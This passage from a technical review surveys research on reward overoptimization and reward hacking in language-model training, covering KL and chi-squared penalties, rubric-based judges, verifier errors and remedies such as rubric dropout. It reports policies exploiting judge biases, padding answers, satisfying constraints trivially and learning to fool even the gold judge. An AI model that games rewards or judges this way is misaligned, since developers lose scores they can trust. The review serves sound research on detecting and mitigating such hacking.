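These findings are compatible because the two papers compared different things. Laidlaw and colleagues compared finished policies, and an unpenalized policy that trains to the end has gone far past its peak. Gao and colleagues compared policies that had moved equally far. A penalty therefore helps a developer who can't tell when to stop, but it probably won't produce a better policy than a well-timed stop. It also doesn't remove the need for gold scores. Laidlaw and colleagues report results for the best β they tried, and finding it required the true reward.

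### Rare but enormous errors

A small KL divergence doesn't always mean that the proxy reward is trustworthy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy's errors are *heavy-tailed* and true quality is not, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence, but almost no gain in true quality. Errors are heavy-tailed when the chance of an error larger than t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t.

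If the chance of an error above t points is 1/t³, an error above 1,000 points occurs in one response in a billion. A policy could write such responses one time in 1,000 and otherwise behave as before. This would raise the average proxy reward by about 1.5 points with a KL divergence of only 0.013 nats from the original policy. If the policy instead wrote responses with errors above a million points one time in 10,000, it would gain about 150 points with a KL divergence of 0.003 nats. The second policy gains more reward while moving less, even though 9,999 out of 10,000 of its responses are no better than before.

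If the errors are normally distributed, such a small move can't raise the average error this much. With a standard deviation of one point, a policy that moves 0.003 nats can raise the average error by at most 0.08 points, and raising it by 150 points would take more than 11,000 nats.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both keep growing. They also prove that if errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit.

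To find out which case applies, they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The 7-billion model's scores on ordinary responses from a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for high-scoring strings of tokens. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the chat model was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would diverge from the chat model by 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 points in average score. The search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, so this is good but incomplete evidence that the errors are light-tailed.

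Since light-tailed, independent errors don't cause overoptimization, Kwa and colleagues conclude that the errors probably depend on quality. Such errors can cause overoptimization even if the proxy is right on average at every level of quality. For example, suppose a proxy scores good and bad responses exactly but makes large random errors on mediocre ones. The highest scores then go to mediocre responses that the proxy overrates, and harder optimization keeps selecting them over good ones.

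Rewards with fixed limits, such as a rubric score between 0 and 1, can't have heavy tails, so the move away from reward models removes this danger. It could return with agents that train on measurements without such limits. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits are naturally heavy-tailed. Clipping its reward would teach it to ignore huge gains and losses. A reward for making programs run faster could have the same problem if a faulty timer sometimes reported a million-fold speed-up.

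### Chi-squared divergence

Laidlaw and colleagues propose replacing KL with *chi-squared divergence*, which penalizes large changes in probability much more heavily. To calculate it, one divides each response's probability under the policy by its probability under the reference, subtracts one, and averages the results over the policy's responses. A response that has become 1,000 times as probable counts as 999 in this average but only 6.9 in the KL average. In the heavy-tailed example, the policy that moved 0.013 nats in KL has a chi-squared divergence of about 1,000, so a chi-squared penalty would detect the change that a KL penalty misses.

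They also prove a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and true rewards on the reference policy's outputs, and measure gains in standard deviations of each reward. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared divergence)]

This guarantee assumes that r is positive and that the policy never does anything the reference policy would never do. It doesn't require errors to be normally distributed or independent. With r = 0.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375, but a proxy gain of 0.5 doesn't guarantee any true gain.

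Developers can estimate r before training by collecting judgments of the reference policy's outputs. But the guarantee weakens quickly as the policy moves away from the reference. For best-of-N, the chi-squared divergence is (N − 1)²/(2N − 1), or roughly N/2 for large N, while the proxy gain grows very slowly. The table assumes normally distributed proxy scores, and its last column shows how well the proxy must correlate with true quality to guarantee any improvement.

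| N | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared divergence | Proxy gain | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.42 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 7.3 | 1.8 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 49 | 2.5 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 499 | 3.2 | 0.99 |

The guarantee requires an almost perfect proxy once the policy has moved 6 nats from its starting point, and reinforcement learning usually moves it much further than that. The guarantee also only rules out a policy worse than the starting one, and a policy can remain better than the starting one long after its gold reward has peaked.

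In the language-model experiment, the median true reward was 16.94 with the chi-squared penalty and 16.81 with KL. That difference of 0.13 is about half the standard deviation across KL runs (0.27). The chi-squared runs varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.07, and this may be the more useful result.

The paper's other proposal, which matters more for agents that act over many steps, is to limit how much the situations a policy reaches can change, along with its choices. A KL penalty usually compares the choices two policies make in the same situation, but small differences in choices can add up to very different situations. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step led to blood glucose far outside the healthy range. Limiting only the change in choices produced a policy no better than the original, while limiting the change in both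 choices and situations cut the loss by about a third.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no limit on choices alone can guarantee an improvement in general. For a chatbot that writes a single response, the two kinds of limit are equivalent. They differ when a language model uses tools or holds a long conversation, but the paper's language-model experiment covers only single responses.

### How far the labels allow a policy to go

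A sensible KL budget also depends on how much the reward model has learned. The scaling law of Aouad and colleagues comes from a ceiling they derive on the gain in gold reward:

gain ≤ σ√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL budget in nats, M is the number of comparisons, and σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward across responses. The overlap p is the chance that a response from the comparison data is also a possible answer to a new prompt.

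Both parts of the formula are related to the fact that the best of n independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, at most σ√(2 ln n) above the mean. A policy with a budget of K nats can be about as selective as picking the best of e^K responses. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt, so the labels can't lead the policy to anything better than the best of those relevant responses.

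With p = 0.01, 100,000 comparisons cover about 2,000 relevant responses. The ceiling on gain is then 3.9σ, and a KL budget above 7.6 nats doesn't raise it. A million comparisons raise the ceiling by 14%, to 4.45σ, and the useful KL budget by 2.3 nats, to 9.9 nats.

By the same formula, the ceiling with 200,000 labels is only 18% higher than with 20,000. The label savings in Asghari's experiment may therefore reflect only a small improvement in gain. If a similar law held there, a method that got 18% more gain from the same labels would appear to need only a tenth as many.

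The experiments behind the law used 1,000 prompts with 300 comparisons each, and tested the reward models on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. They covered both best-of-N and *policy tilting*, which reweights sampled responses using the exponential formula for the ideal KL-penalized policy. Both methods showed the same slow growth with more labels, even when noise flipped a third of them. Best-of-8,192 corresponds to only 8 nats, so these tests provide little evidence about policies that have moved much further.

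The theory has other limits:

- It treats each response's reward as an independent draw, so comparing two responses reveals nothing about a third. Real reward models generalize between similar responses, and p is only a crude stand-in for this.
- It assumes that the developer chooses the pairs without knowing anything about their rewards. It therefore doesn't cover refreshed reward models, because earlier labels influence the policy that writes the next pairs.
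- It doesn't predict a decline. With the ideal proxy used in the proof, exceeding the useful budget wastes effort but does no harm. The decline in real runs must come from reward models that make worse use of their labels.

7.6 nats also isn't a stopping point for a PPO run, because the ceiling describes a policy that gains as much as possible from every nat, and reinforcement learning gains less.

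### Capping each reward

When a developer combines several rewards, each may stop being useful at a different point. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, proposed capping each reward at that point. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, with one reward for matching the wording of a reference reply and another for matching its intent. The gold score, an average of other text-quality measures, rose and then fell as either reward increased.

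The two rewards were correlated, so the best caps for the pair differed from the best cap for each one alone. The most successful method held both rewards at their caps while keeping the policy as close as possible to the original model. During training, it lowered a reward's weight when that reward was above its cap and raised the weight when it was below. This method beat ordinary PPO with a KL penalty and was more stable when training ran three times as long.

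Setting the caps 10% too high or too low reduced performance. Moskovitz and colleagues found the caps by using gold scores from several runs, or by searching during a single longer run. OpenAI could in principle have capped the thumbs-up reward that helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, but choosing the cap would have required a good measure of what users valued in the long term.

Results were less encouraging when *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) capped the proxy reward of a larger, 7-billion-parameter policy. The proxy reward stayed near the cap, as intended, but the gold reward kept changing. Many different policies can earn the same proxy score, so the policy's behaviour can change even when the score is held steady.

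### Staying near the reward model's training data

Dai and colleagues' method, BSPO, limits the policy to the kinds of text on which the reward model was trained. They train the reward model to predict the next token in its training responses as well as to score them. If the policy chooses a token whose predicted probability is zero at that point, BSPO assigns that choice the lowest possible value and leaves the values of other tokens unchanged. In practice, the rule has to use a cut-off slightly above zero, because a language model gives every token at least a tiny probability.

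One test of the idea compared responses written during reinforcement learning with responses from the initial model. The reward model picked the same winner as the gold model 75.9% of the time when the responses contained only supported tokens, but 58.1% of the time when they contained unsupported ones. Overoptimization also coincided with a sharp rise in unsupported tokens.

With BSPO, the gold reward kept rising for all three proxy reward models, which had between 774 million and 2.7 billion parameters. Most of the alternatives, including KL penalties, caps and ensembles of four reward models, still overoptimized. Some policies with a KL penalty began to decline at distances where BSPO was still improving, which suggests that the direction a policy moves matters more than how far it moves. The gold model had only 8 billion parameters, so the result needs repeating with a stronger judge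 or with people.

BSPO wouldn't catch every kind of overoptimization. It could miss a 900-word answer even if the reward model has never seen one that long, because each word can still be ordinary. It would also miss habits that are a problem only when repeated, such as putting "galactic" in nearly every story. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes that the reward model is accurate on its training data and that the prompts are familiar.

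BSPO might also treat a frontier policy's correct solution as an error if the solution is unlike anything in the comparison data. Collecting labels on new outputs would help by widening the range of text the data covers. A researcher could combine the two methods, using BSPO to keep the policy within that range until the next batch of labels arrives.

### Hedging best-of-N

In best-of-N, a developer can limit optimization by making the selection less greedy. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) study three ways to do this in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. The simplest is to lower N. *Soft best-of-N* picks one of the N responses with probability proportional to exp(λ × proxy score). A small λ makes the choice nearly uniform, while a large λ almost always selects the response with the highest proxy score. *Best-of-Poisson* draws a new random N for each prompt,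 which closely approximates the ideal KL-penalized policy without training.

Their algorithm, HedgeTune, chooses the setting from a sample of responses with both proxy and gold scores. In one simulation, the proxy was wrong about only the top 5% of responses. Once N reached about 50, hedging increased the true reward by about 10% over ordinary best-of-N. At that point, the proxy is wrong about the response it scores highest about 92% of the time. Hedging also recovered the peak gold reward in experiments with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and trained reward models of 44 million parameters.

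HedgeTune assumes that the gold reward has at most one peak or trough as selection becomes stronger. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that this is true for any bounded gold reward, but it doesn't hold for all of them. For example, suppose a response is good if its proxy score lies between the 90th and 99th percentiles or in the top 0.01%, and bad otherwise. Best-of-20 returns a good response about 70% of the time, best-of-1,000 about 10%, and best-of-100,000 almost always. Averaging over many prompts usually gives a smoother curve, but a developer should plot the whole curve before trusting the setting that HedgeTune finds.

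### What long training does to the reference policy

Early RLHF runs were short enough for the original model to serve as the reference throughout. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, KL divergence from the original model grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so a run ten times as long would end with about 100 times the divergence.

Longer responses make a fixed budget tighter, because the KL divergence of a response adds up over its tokens. Spread over 20,000 tokens of reasoning, 7.6 nats would let each token become only about 0.04% more probable on average. Learning new skills also requires the policy to move away from the original model. If the original model solves a problem once in a million attempts, a policy that always solves it has moved at least 13.8 nats on that problem. A budget small enough to protect against a poor reward would prevent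 the policy from learning such skills.

One solution is to update the reference. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) describes how GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, originally measured KL from a fixed reference, such as the model after supervised fine-tuning. Later variants can use the current policy instead. Such a penalty limits how fast the policy moves but not how far it goes. It can still help keep training stable. In the paper's small experiments, which trained models from scratch, removing the penalty made errors increase during training. So the presence of a KL term in a training recipe is not evidence that the recipe limits overoptimization. Some developers may leave the term out, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the objective then does not include the base model.

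*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested periodically replacing the reference with the latest policy. Wolf's resets did the opposite, returning the policy to its starting point. With a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, updating the reference worked better than a fixed penalty. It also worked better than a penalty that weakened on a schedule, perhaps because the updates kept the policy near good responses it had already found.

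In theory, though, repeatedly updating the reference gradually removes the limit. If each stage trains to completion, the policy after i stages is the same as one trained from the original reference with a penalty of β/i. With β = 0.1, the one-in-a-million trick from earlier would appear in 2% of responses after the first stage and 99.8% after the second. Updating can also preserve bad habits. If a policy has learned to mention goblins by the time it becomes the reference, the penalty will discourage later training from removing the habit.

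A safer rule would update the reference only after people have checked the policy's outputs and found them improved. University researchers could compare this rule with automatic updates on a small model, using a strong gold scorer in place of people. If the checked version reached a higher gold reward for the same amount of training, laboratories would have a reason to pay for human review at each update. At frontier scale, the benefit would depend on whether reviewers could still recognize an improvement.

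## Do language-model judges with rubrics fail in the same way?

Language-model judges with rubrics mostly fail in the same way. When the judge is weak, the gold reward rises, peaks and falls while the proxy keeps climbing, just as it does in training against a preference reward model. A stronger judge removes much of that decline, but it can't fix a rubric that leaves out something important. Such an omission is harder to notice than a weak judge because most gold scores in these experiments use rubrics too.

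### From verdicts to a reward

On tasks that no program can check, the rubric reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met. A language model usually writes the criteria for each prompt.

Most of the experiments below train with GRPO, which samples a group of responses to the same prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then makes the above-average responses more probable, so only differences in reward within the group matter.

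### How training finds a judge's bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split a judge's score into three parts:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias is the points given for features that don't make an answer better, such as self-praise. Hacking occurs when the average bias grows during training while average true quality stalls or falls. Noise differs from one response to the next, so it mostly cancels over many updates, but a bias favours the same feature every time. Early in training, the policy can raise its reward through both quality and bias. Once the responses in a group are about equally good, the bias determines which ones score above average. Dividing by the standard deviation then lets even a small bias have a large effect.

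Nobody can observe these parts separately in an ordinary judge, so the team added a known bias. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy with a 27-billion-parameter judge. A second judge added 0.5 points whenever it found a chosen feature: certain words, blessings, self-praise or a particular layout. An answer with the feature and an ordinary score of 0.4 therefore beat an answer without it that scored 0.8.

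Hacking occurred in six of the eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, training without the added bias raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

The policy found a bias sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers. On instruction-following tasks, hacking began at step 116 for the favoured words, which were slightly more common in successful answers, and at step 478 for self-praise, which was more common in unsuccessful ones. Six runs are limited evidence, but Hahm's experiment showed something similar for a preference reward model, which learned to favour a word that often appeared in good answers.

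Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for hacking in the training logs without seeing the unbiased score. Its best version located the start of hacking to within 20 steps on average by comparing early and late responses. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six cases.

### Weak judges produce the familiar curve

The best evidence on unaltered judges comes from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026). They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the same responses against the same rubrics. Every 25 steps, the team calculated the share of criteria newly marked as met by the training judge that all three frontier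 models rejected.

| | GPT-4o-mini as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the frontier models before training, medical / science | 83% / 76% | 92% / 92% |
| New credits that all three reject, medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credits that all three reject, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Change in overall quality without a rubric, medical | −2.26 | −0.95 |
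| Change in overall quality without a rubric, science | −1.65 | −0.31 |

*The last two rows compare the trained policy with the original model on a scale of 1 to 7.*

By the end of the medical run, about two thirds of what the weak judge newly rewarded was wrong. With policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, that share again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the other judge, but they were of similar kinds, such as accepting half of a two-part requirement or treating something the answer only implied as stated.

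On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Under the 2022 law for reward models, it would have lost more than half its gain by then if its distance from the original policy had grown in proportion to training steps, as distance roughly did in Gao's unpenalized runs. The comparison is loose because the rubric curves are plotted against training steps, not KL divergence, and these policies may have moved away from the original more slowly.

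In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen policy, GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold judge. On difficult medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell about 22 points from its peak.

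These curves have no established formula yet. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) links larger policies and larger judges to higher gold scores, but it fits six coefficients to only 16 configurations and doesn't present the fit as a general law.

### What a stronger judge leaves in place

With the stronger judge, the training reward and the frontier models' rubric scores rose together, so plotting only those two would have shown no overoptimization. Mahmoud and colleagues then asked the same three frontier models to compare the trained medical policy with the original model. The frontier models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

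The trained policy's answers were more complete (up 1.07 points on the 7-point scale) but less factually correct (down 0.85) and much less concise (down 2.91). The rubrics encouraged this because about 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, while less than 9% depended on checking that claims were true or that unwanted content was absent. Listing every way an answer could mislead is much harder than listing the facts it should mention.

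HealthBench can't fully reveal this fault, because three quarters of the weight in its physician-written rubrics also rewards including things. In the run with the strong judge, the HealthBench score kept rising even though the frontier models preferred the original when they judged without a rubric. Yang's gold judge also grades against rubrics, so it is better at detecting a training judge's mistakes than at detecting what the rubrics omit. The judgments without a rubric are also imperfect, because the frontier models may simply favor short answers. Physicians comparing the answers without a rubric would provide stronger evidence.

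The weighted sum is also a problem because a response can make up for missing an essential point by collecting several minor ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a paper on clinical advice, describes an emergency in which the trained policy did not say to call 911 until 2,165 characters into its answer. In the same paper, grouping the criteria so that they had to be met together recovered a third of the lost quality, while shortening the answers recovered almost none. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, likewise found that some parts of a rubric score fall while the total rises. They propose comparing responses on each part separately.

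Even a judge that agrees closely with the gold judge can be unsafe to train against. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* compared judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters that scored responses without reasoning first. Larger judges delayed hacking and raised the peak gold score, much as larger reward models did in 2022, but every policy was hacking severely by the end of training. Giving the 14-billion-parameter judge rubrics written by the gold judge didn't prevent the hacking.

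When policies were trained against judges that had learned to reason from the gold judge's reasoning, the gold score kept rising. But when the researchers read one such policy's outputs, they found that it had learned to fool the gold judge too. The policy also won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on a popular benchmark that uses a different judge. A small gap between proxy and gold scores is reassuring only if outputs that fool the proxy can't also fool the gold judge.

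### Testing and repairing the rubrics

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models write rubrics that reward dishonest answers. Each task supplies a few documents and asks for a conclusion they don't support, so an honest answer has to say that the evidence is insufficient. One task asks for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents include no prevention trials, and one model-written rubric treated their absence as a reason to answer 0.0%. Under that rubric, a dishonest answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest one scored 36.

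Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 such tasks. Claude Opus 5 then wrote answers designed to score well, and a fixed judge graded them. A dishonest answer matched or beat the honest one on 8% of tasks with the best rubric writer and 26% with the worst. Stronger models generally wrote better rubrics. On a harder set of 45 tasks, three models were told to reward faithful use of the evidence, but 22%, 36% and 49% of their rubrics were still exploitable. Rubrics written from a prepared list of permitted and forbidden claims never failed on this set, so the tasks can be graded.

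These percentages are rough. When Qin and colleagues changed only the model that decided whether an answer was dishonest, the failure rate for one set of rubrics rose from 33% to 76%. The tasks also target a known weakness, so the rates don't apply to ordinary prompts.

Developers can search for such faults before training. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to write a bad answer that passes every criterion and another to revise the rubric until that answer fails. For example, a rubric that checks only whether an answer names Paris as France's capital gives full marks to an answer that also places Paris in Asia. The revised rubric checks the location too.

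After up to seven rounds of revision, the rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics generated in one step and 74.0% for the best competing method. The number of criteria barely changed, so the improvement came from better criteria. Policies trained on the revised rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. But these are final scores, so they don't show whether the gold reward would still peak and fall in a longer run.

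### What a panel adds

A panel of judges can reduce mistakes that only one judge makes, but it can't supply a missing criterion, because all its members grade against the same rubric. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy with single judges and pairs of judges in *Judging the Judges*. Each judge read the whole rubric and gave one rating.

| Training reward | HealthBench score |
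|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 0.338 |
| Average of those two | 0.307 |
| Average, ignoring responses on which they strongly disagree | 0.347 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0.339 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence and ignoring strong disagreements | 0.364 |

Averaging the judges' scores did worse than using the better judge alone. The gains came from ignoring responses on which the judges strongly disagreed, by giving them the average reward of the other responses in their group. This differs from the disagreement penalty in reward-model ensembles, which lowers the scores of such responses.

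The improvement is less certain than the table suggests. Liu and colleagues chose the disagreement cut-off using part of HealthBench itself, and the score on that part didn't rise or fall steadily as more responses were ignored. It was 0.314 with none ignored, 0.273 with 2%, and 0.330 with 5%. On a science benchmark with five runs per method, the best pair's advantage over the best single judge wasn't statistically significant.

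Filtering can also discard useful warnings, because one judge may correctly flag a dangerous answer that the other misses. Judges in larger panels make correlated errors, as reward models in an ensemble do. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges were worth only about 2.2 independent ones.

### Which remedies carry over

Using a better scorer and stopping early both help with rubric judges, as they do with preference reward models. A KL penalty seems to help no more than it did with those models. Early stopping normally requires gold scores, but Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that doesn't. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled answers, and measured how much less probable those answers were under the policy without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to satisfy the rubric without seeing it. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking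 within 100 steps of the peak in the frontier models' scores. The signal tracks rubric scores, so it wouldn't reveal a fault in the rubric.

Rubrics also allow new remedies, because developers can change or hide individual criteria. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang and colleagues ignore a random selection of criteria at each training step. They ignore the same criteria for every response to a given prompt, so the responses' scores remain comparable.

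Suppose two responses each beat their group by five points, one by meeting a single criterion worth five points and the other by meeting five criteria worth one each. If dropout ignores a random half of the criteria, the first response keeps either all five points of its advantage or none, while the second usually keeps two or three. Both keep 2.5 on average. Dropout therefore makes the advantage from a trick that satisfies one criterion less reliable, but no smaller on average than the advantage from meeting several. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition, not as an established explanation.

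Dropping 30–50% of the criteria worked best. Averaged over steps 400 to 600, the 8-billion-parameter policy's gold score on medical questions was 28.2% without dropout and 30.1% with half the criteria dropped. On science questions, the scores were 50.4% and 57.4%, respectively. With 60% dropped, the medical score was slightly worse than without dropout. Dropping similar criteria together helped further, because otherwise a near-duplicate of a dropped criterion can keep rewarding the same trick. If three criteria repeat one requirement, dropping each with 50% probability removes all three only one time in eight.

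Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. The science score still fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 22 without dropout. Peak scores with and without dropout were close, especially on medical questions, so a developer who could stop training at the right moment would gain little from dropout. It resembles a KL penalty in this respect.

Developers can also correct a judge's instructions. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a run in which keyword searches flagged 75% of the policy's answers as containing claims that the answer was correct or met the rubric. When the researchers told the same judge to give no credit for such claims alone, the average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. That policy had first learned to imitate answers written to satisfy the rubric. Another policy, which had instead trained on its own outputs with a teacher's guidance, rarely made such claims, and its score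 barely changed.

The remedy for omissions is to change what the rubric rewards. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) adds a reward for making each part of an answer necessary and correct, which directly addresses padding. Updating the rubric during training, as *DR Tulu* (2025) does for research reports, is the closest equivalent to refreshing a reward model. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), DR Tulu keeps adding rules against new hacks as they appear. Writing a new rule takes much less work than collecting thousands of comparisons, but a person or a model has to detect the problem first.

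## Is the hacking of verifiable rewards a separate problem?

The hacking of verifiable rewards is partly a separate problem. A test suite or answer checker is an imperfect proxy, and training against one can raise the proxy reward while the gold reward falls, just as with a reward model. But hacks spread differently when the reward is pass or fail, and developers can repair a program in ways they can't repair a reward model.

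### A program can produce the same curve

Hacking verifiable rewards and overoptimizing learned reward models can be seen as one problem. In both, the optimizer maximizes a score that contains errors, and any response that scores higher than it deserves becomes more common. On this view, it shouldn't matter whether the score comes from a neural network or a script.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest evidence for this because its gold reward is exact. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why a program allowed or blocked an AI agent's action. The program considers ten features of the situation, such as the tool and the level of authorization. There are only 124,416 possible situations, so the team could compute exactly which features settled each decision. An explanation earns a high gold reward if it cites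 those features and no others.

The team then trained the model for 150 steps against each of seven kinds of flawed verifier.

| Training reward | How often it prefers the worse explanation | Final gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0% | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Uses an outdated copy of the program | 2–4% | 0.88, 0.84 |
| Treats similar features as identical | 3% | 0.84, 0.81 |
| Has a language model identify the cited features | 9% | 0.87 |
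| Misreads 5% of features at random | 4% | 0.82 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 14% | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Checks that the deciding features are cited | 13% | 0.69 |
| Checks that the cited features settle the decision | 21% | 0.67, 0.64 |
| Checks only the decision | 50% | 0.71 |

*The gold reward started at 0.73. Two figures are from two runs. Ties count as half a wrong preference.*

The two verifiers that check cited features without penalizing irrelevant ones trained the model to pad its explanations. In one explanation from late in training, it cited eight features when three had settled the decision. With the verifier that checks whether the cited features settle the decision, the proxy reward ended at 0.94 while the gold reward fell from 0.73 to 0.67. The verifier that checks only the decision failed because nearly every response got full marks, so 137 of the 150 steps had no differences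 in reward to learn from.

Arunkumar and colleagues measured the values in the middle column on prepared explanations, without a policy. These values, together with whether a verifier scores too high or too low on average, predicted fairly well which verifiers would do harm, but not how much. When the team repeated the experiment with other software and a second model, the 21% verifier lowered the gold reward in all ten runs, but by 0.02 to 0.10 instead of the original 0.22. They couldn't explain the difference.

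A reward can also fail when the program checks answers correctly. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that check constraints a user adds to a request, such as including exactly five numbers. Under that constraint, DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request with little more than "No." and five digits, which passed. Judges rated this answer 2.0 out of 10, and they rated the model's answer to the same request without the constraint 9.3.

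The team then trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on such constraints, in five configurations. On average, the models' score for meeting constraints rose from 27% to 45%, while the quality of their answers fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. Quality fell most on constraints about individual words, which the starting models found hardest. The same change appears in three released pairs of OLMo 3 models, from before and after a stage of reinforcement learning that included these tasks, although that stage included other tasks too.

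This is the same fault as a rubric that leaves something out, so a more accurate constraint checker wouldn't help.

### What sets a program's errors apart

One argument for treating the hacking of verifiable rewards as a separate problem is that pass/fail checkers and reward models make different kinds of mistakes. A reward model gives almost every response a slightly wrong score, while a test suite gives the right result for most programs and a completely wrong one for a few. The test suite also accepts the same wrong program every time. Once someone finds such a program, they can write a test that rejects it and confirm that the test works before training resumes.

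The consequences of verifier errors depend less on their number than on whether the policy can learn to trigger them. Suppose a verifier accepts a fraction f of wrong responses and rejects a fraction m of correct ones, both at random. A correct response then earns 1 − f − m more than a wrong one on average. If f and m are both 15%, the difference is 0.7 instead of 1, so the policy learns more slowly but in the right direction.

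*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors and repeatedly finds this contrast between errors a model can learn to exploit and errors it can't. In one study, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark after training with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. In another, training with a checker that wrongly accepted responses containing the word "python" left accuracy at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a clean checker. The model didn't learn to use a trigger that worked only half the time, because honest answers earned more reward.

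Reward models have repeatable weaknesses too, such as the one that led a policy to put "galactic" in nearly every story. But a hack of a pass/fail reward earns the full reward immediately, so the policy doesn't have to move far to exploit it. If the starting policy uses a hack in 1% of its samples, using it every time takes a KL divergence of only 4.6 nats, about the same as best-of-270.

### When training only reweights what the policy already does

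With a pass/fail reward, the optimal KL-penalized policy makes every accepted response more probable by the same factor, so the ratio of hacks to correct responses stays the same as in the starting policy. As the penalty approaches zero, the policy approaches the starting policy with all rejected responses removed, and its KL divergence from the starting policy approaches ln(1/A), where A is the share of the starting policy's responses that the verifier accepts.

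*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* explains why even a very weak penalty matters in this theory. Without a penalty, all policies that always pass are equally good. A penalty that shrinks toward zero selects the policy that keeps the original proportions among passing answers.

| Task | Correct at start | Hacks at start | Correct at end | Hacks at end | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
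| Easy | 20% | 1% | 95% | 5% | 1.6 |
| Hard | 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 91% | 4.5 |
| Hard, with 99% of hacks patched | 0.1% | 0.01% | 91% | 9% | 6.8 |

The verifier's pass rate is 100% in all three rows. The gold reward also rises in all three, even on the hard task, where accuracy goes from 0.1% to 9%. Because the gold reward never peaks and then falls, stopping early can't help, and this reward hacking isn't overoptimization in the strict sense.

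A KL limit doesn't help here either. A limit of 1.6 nats would let the policy finish learning the easy task, but on the hard task it would stop at 45% hacks and 4.5% correct, still ten to one. On the hard task, the honest solution is also further from the starting policy (6.8 nats) than the hack is (4.5 nats), so any limit loose enough to let the policy learn the patched task would also let it learn the hack.

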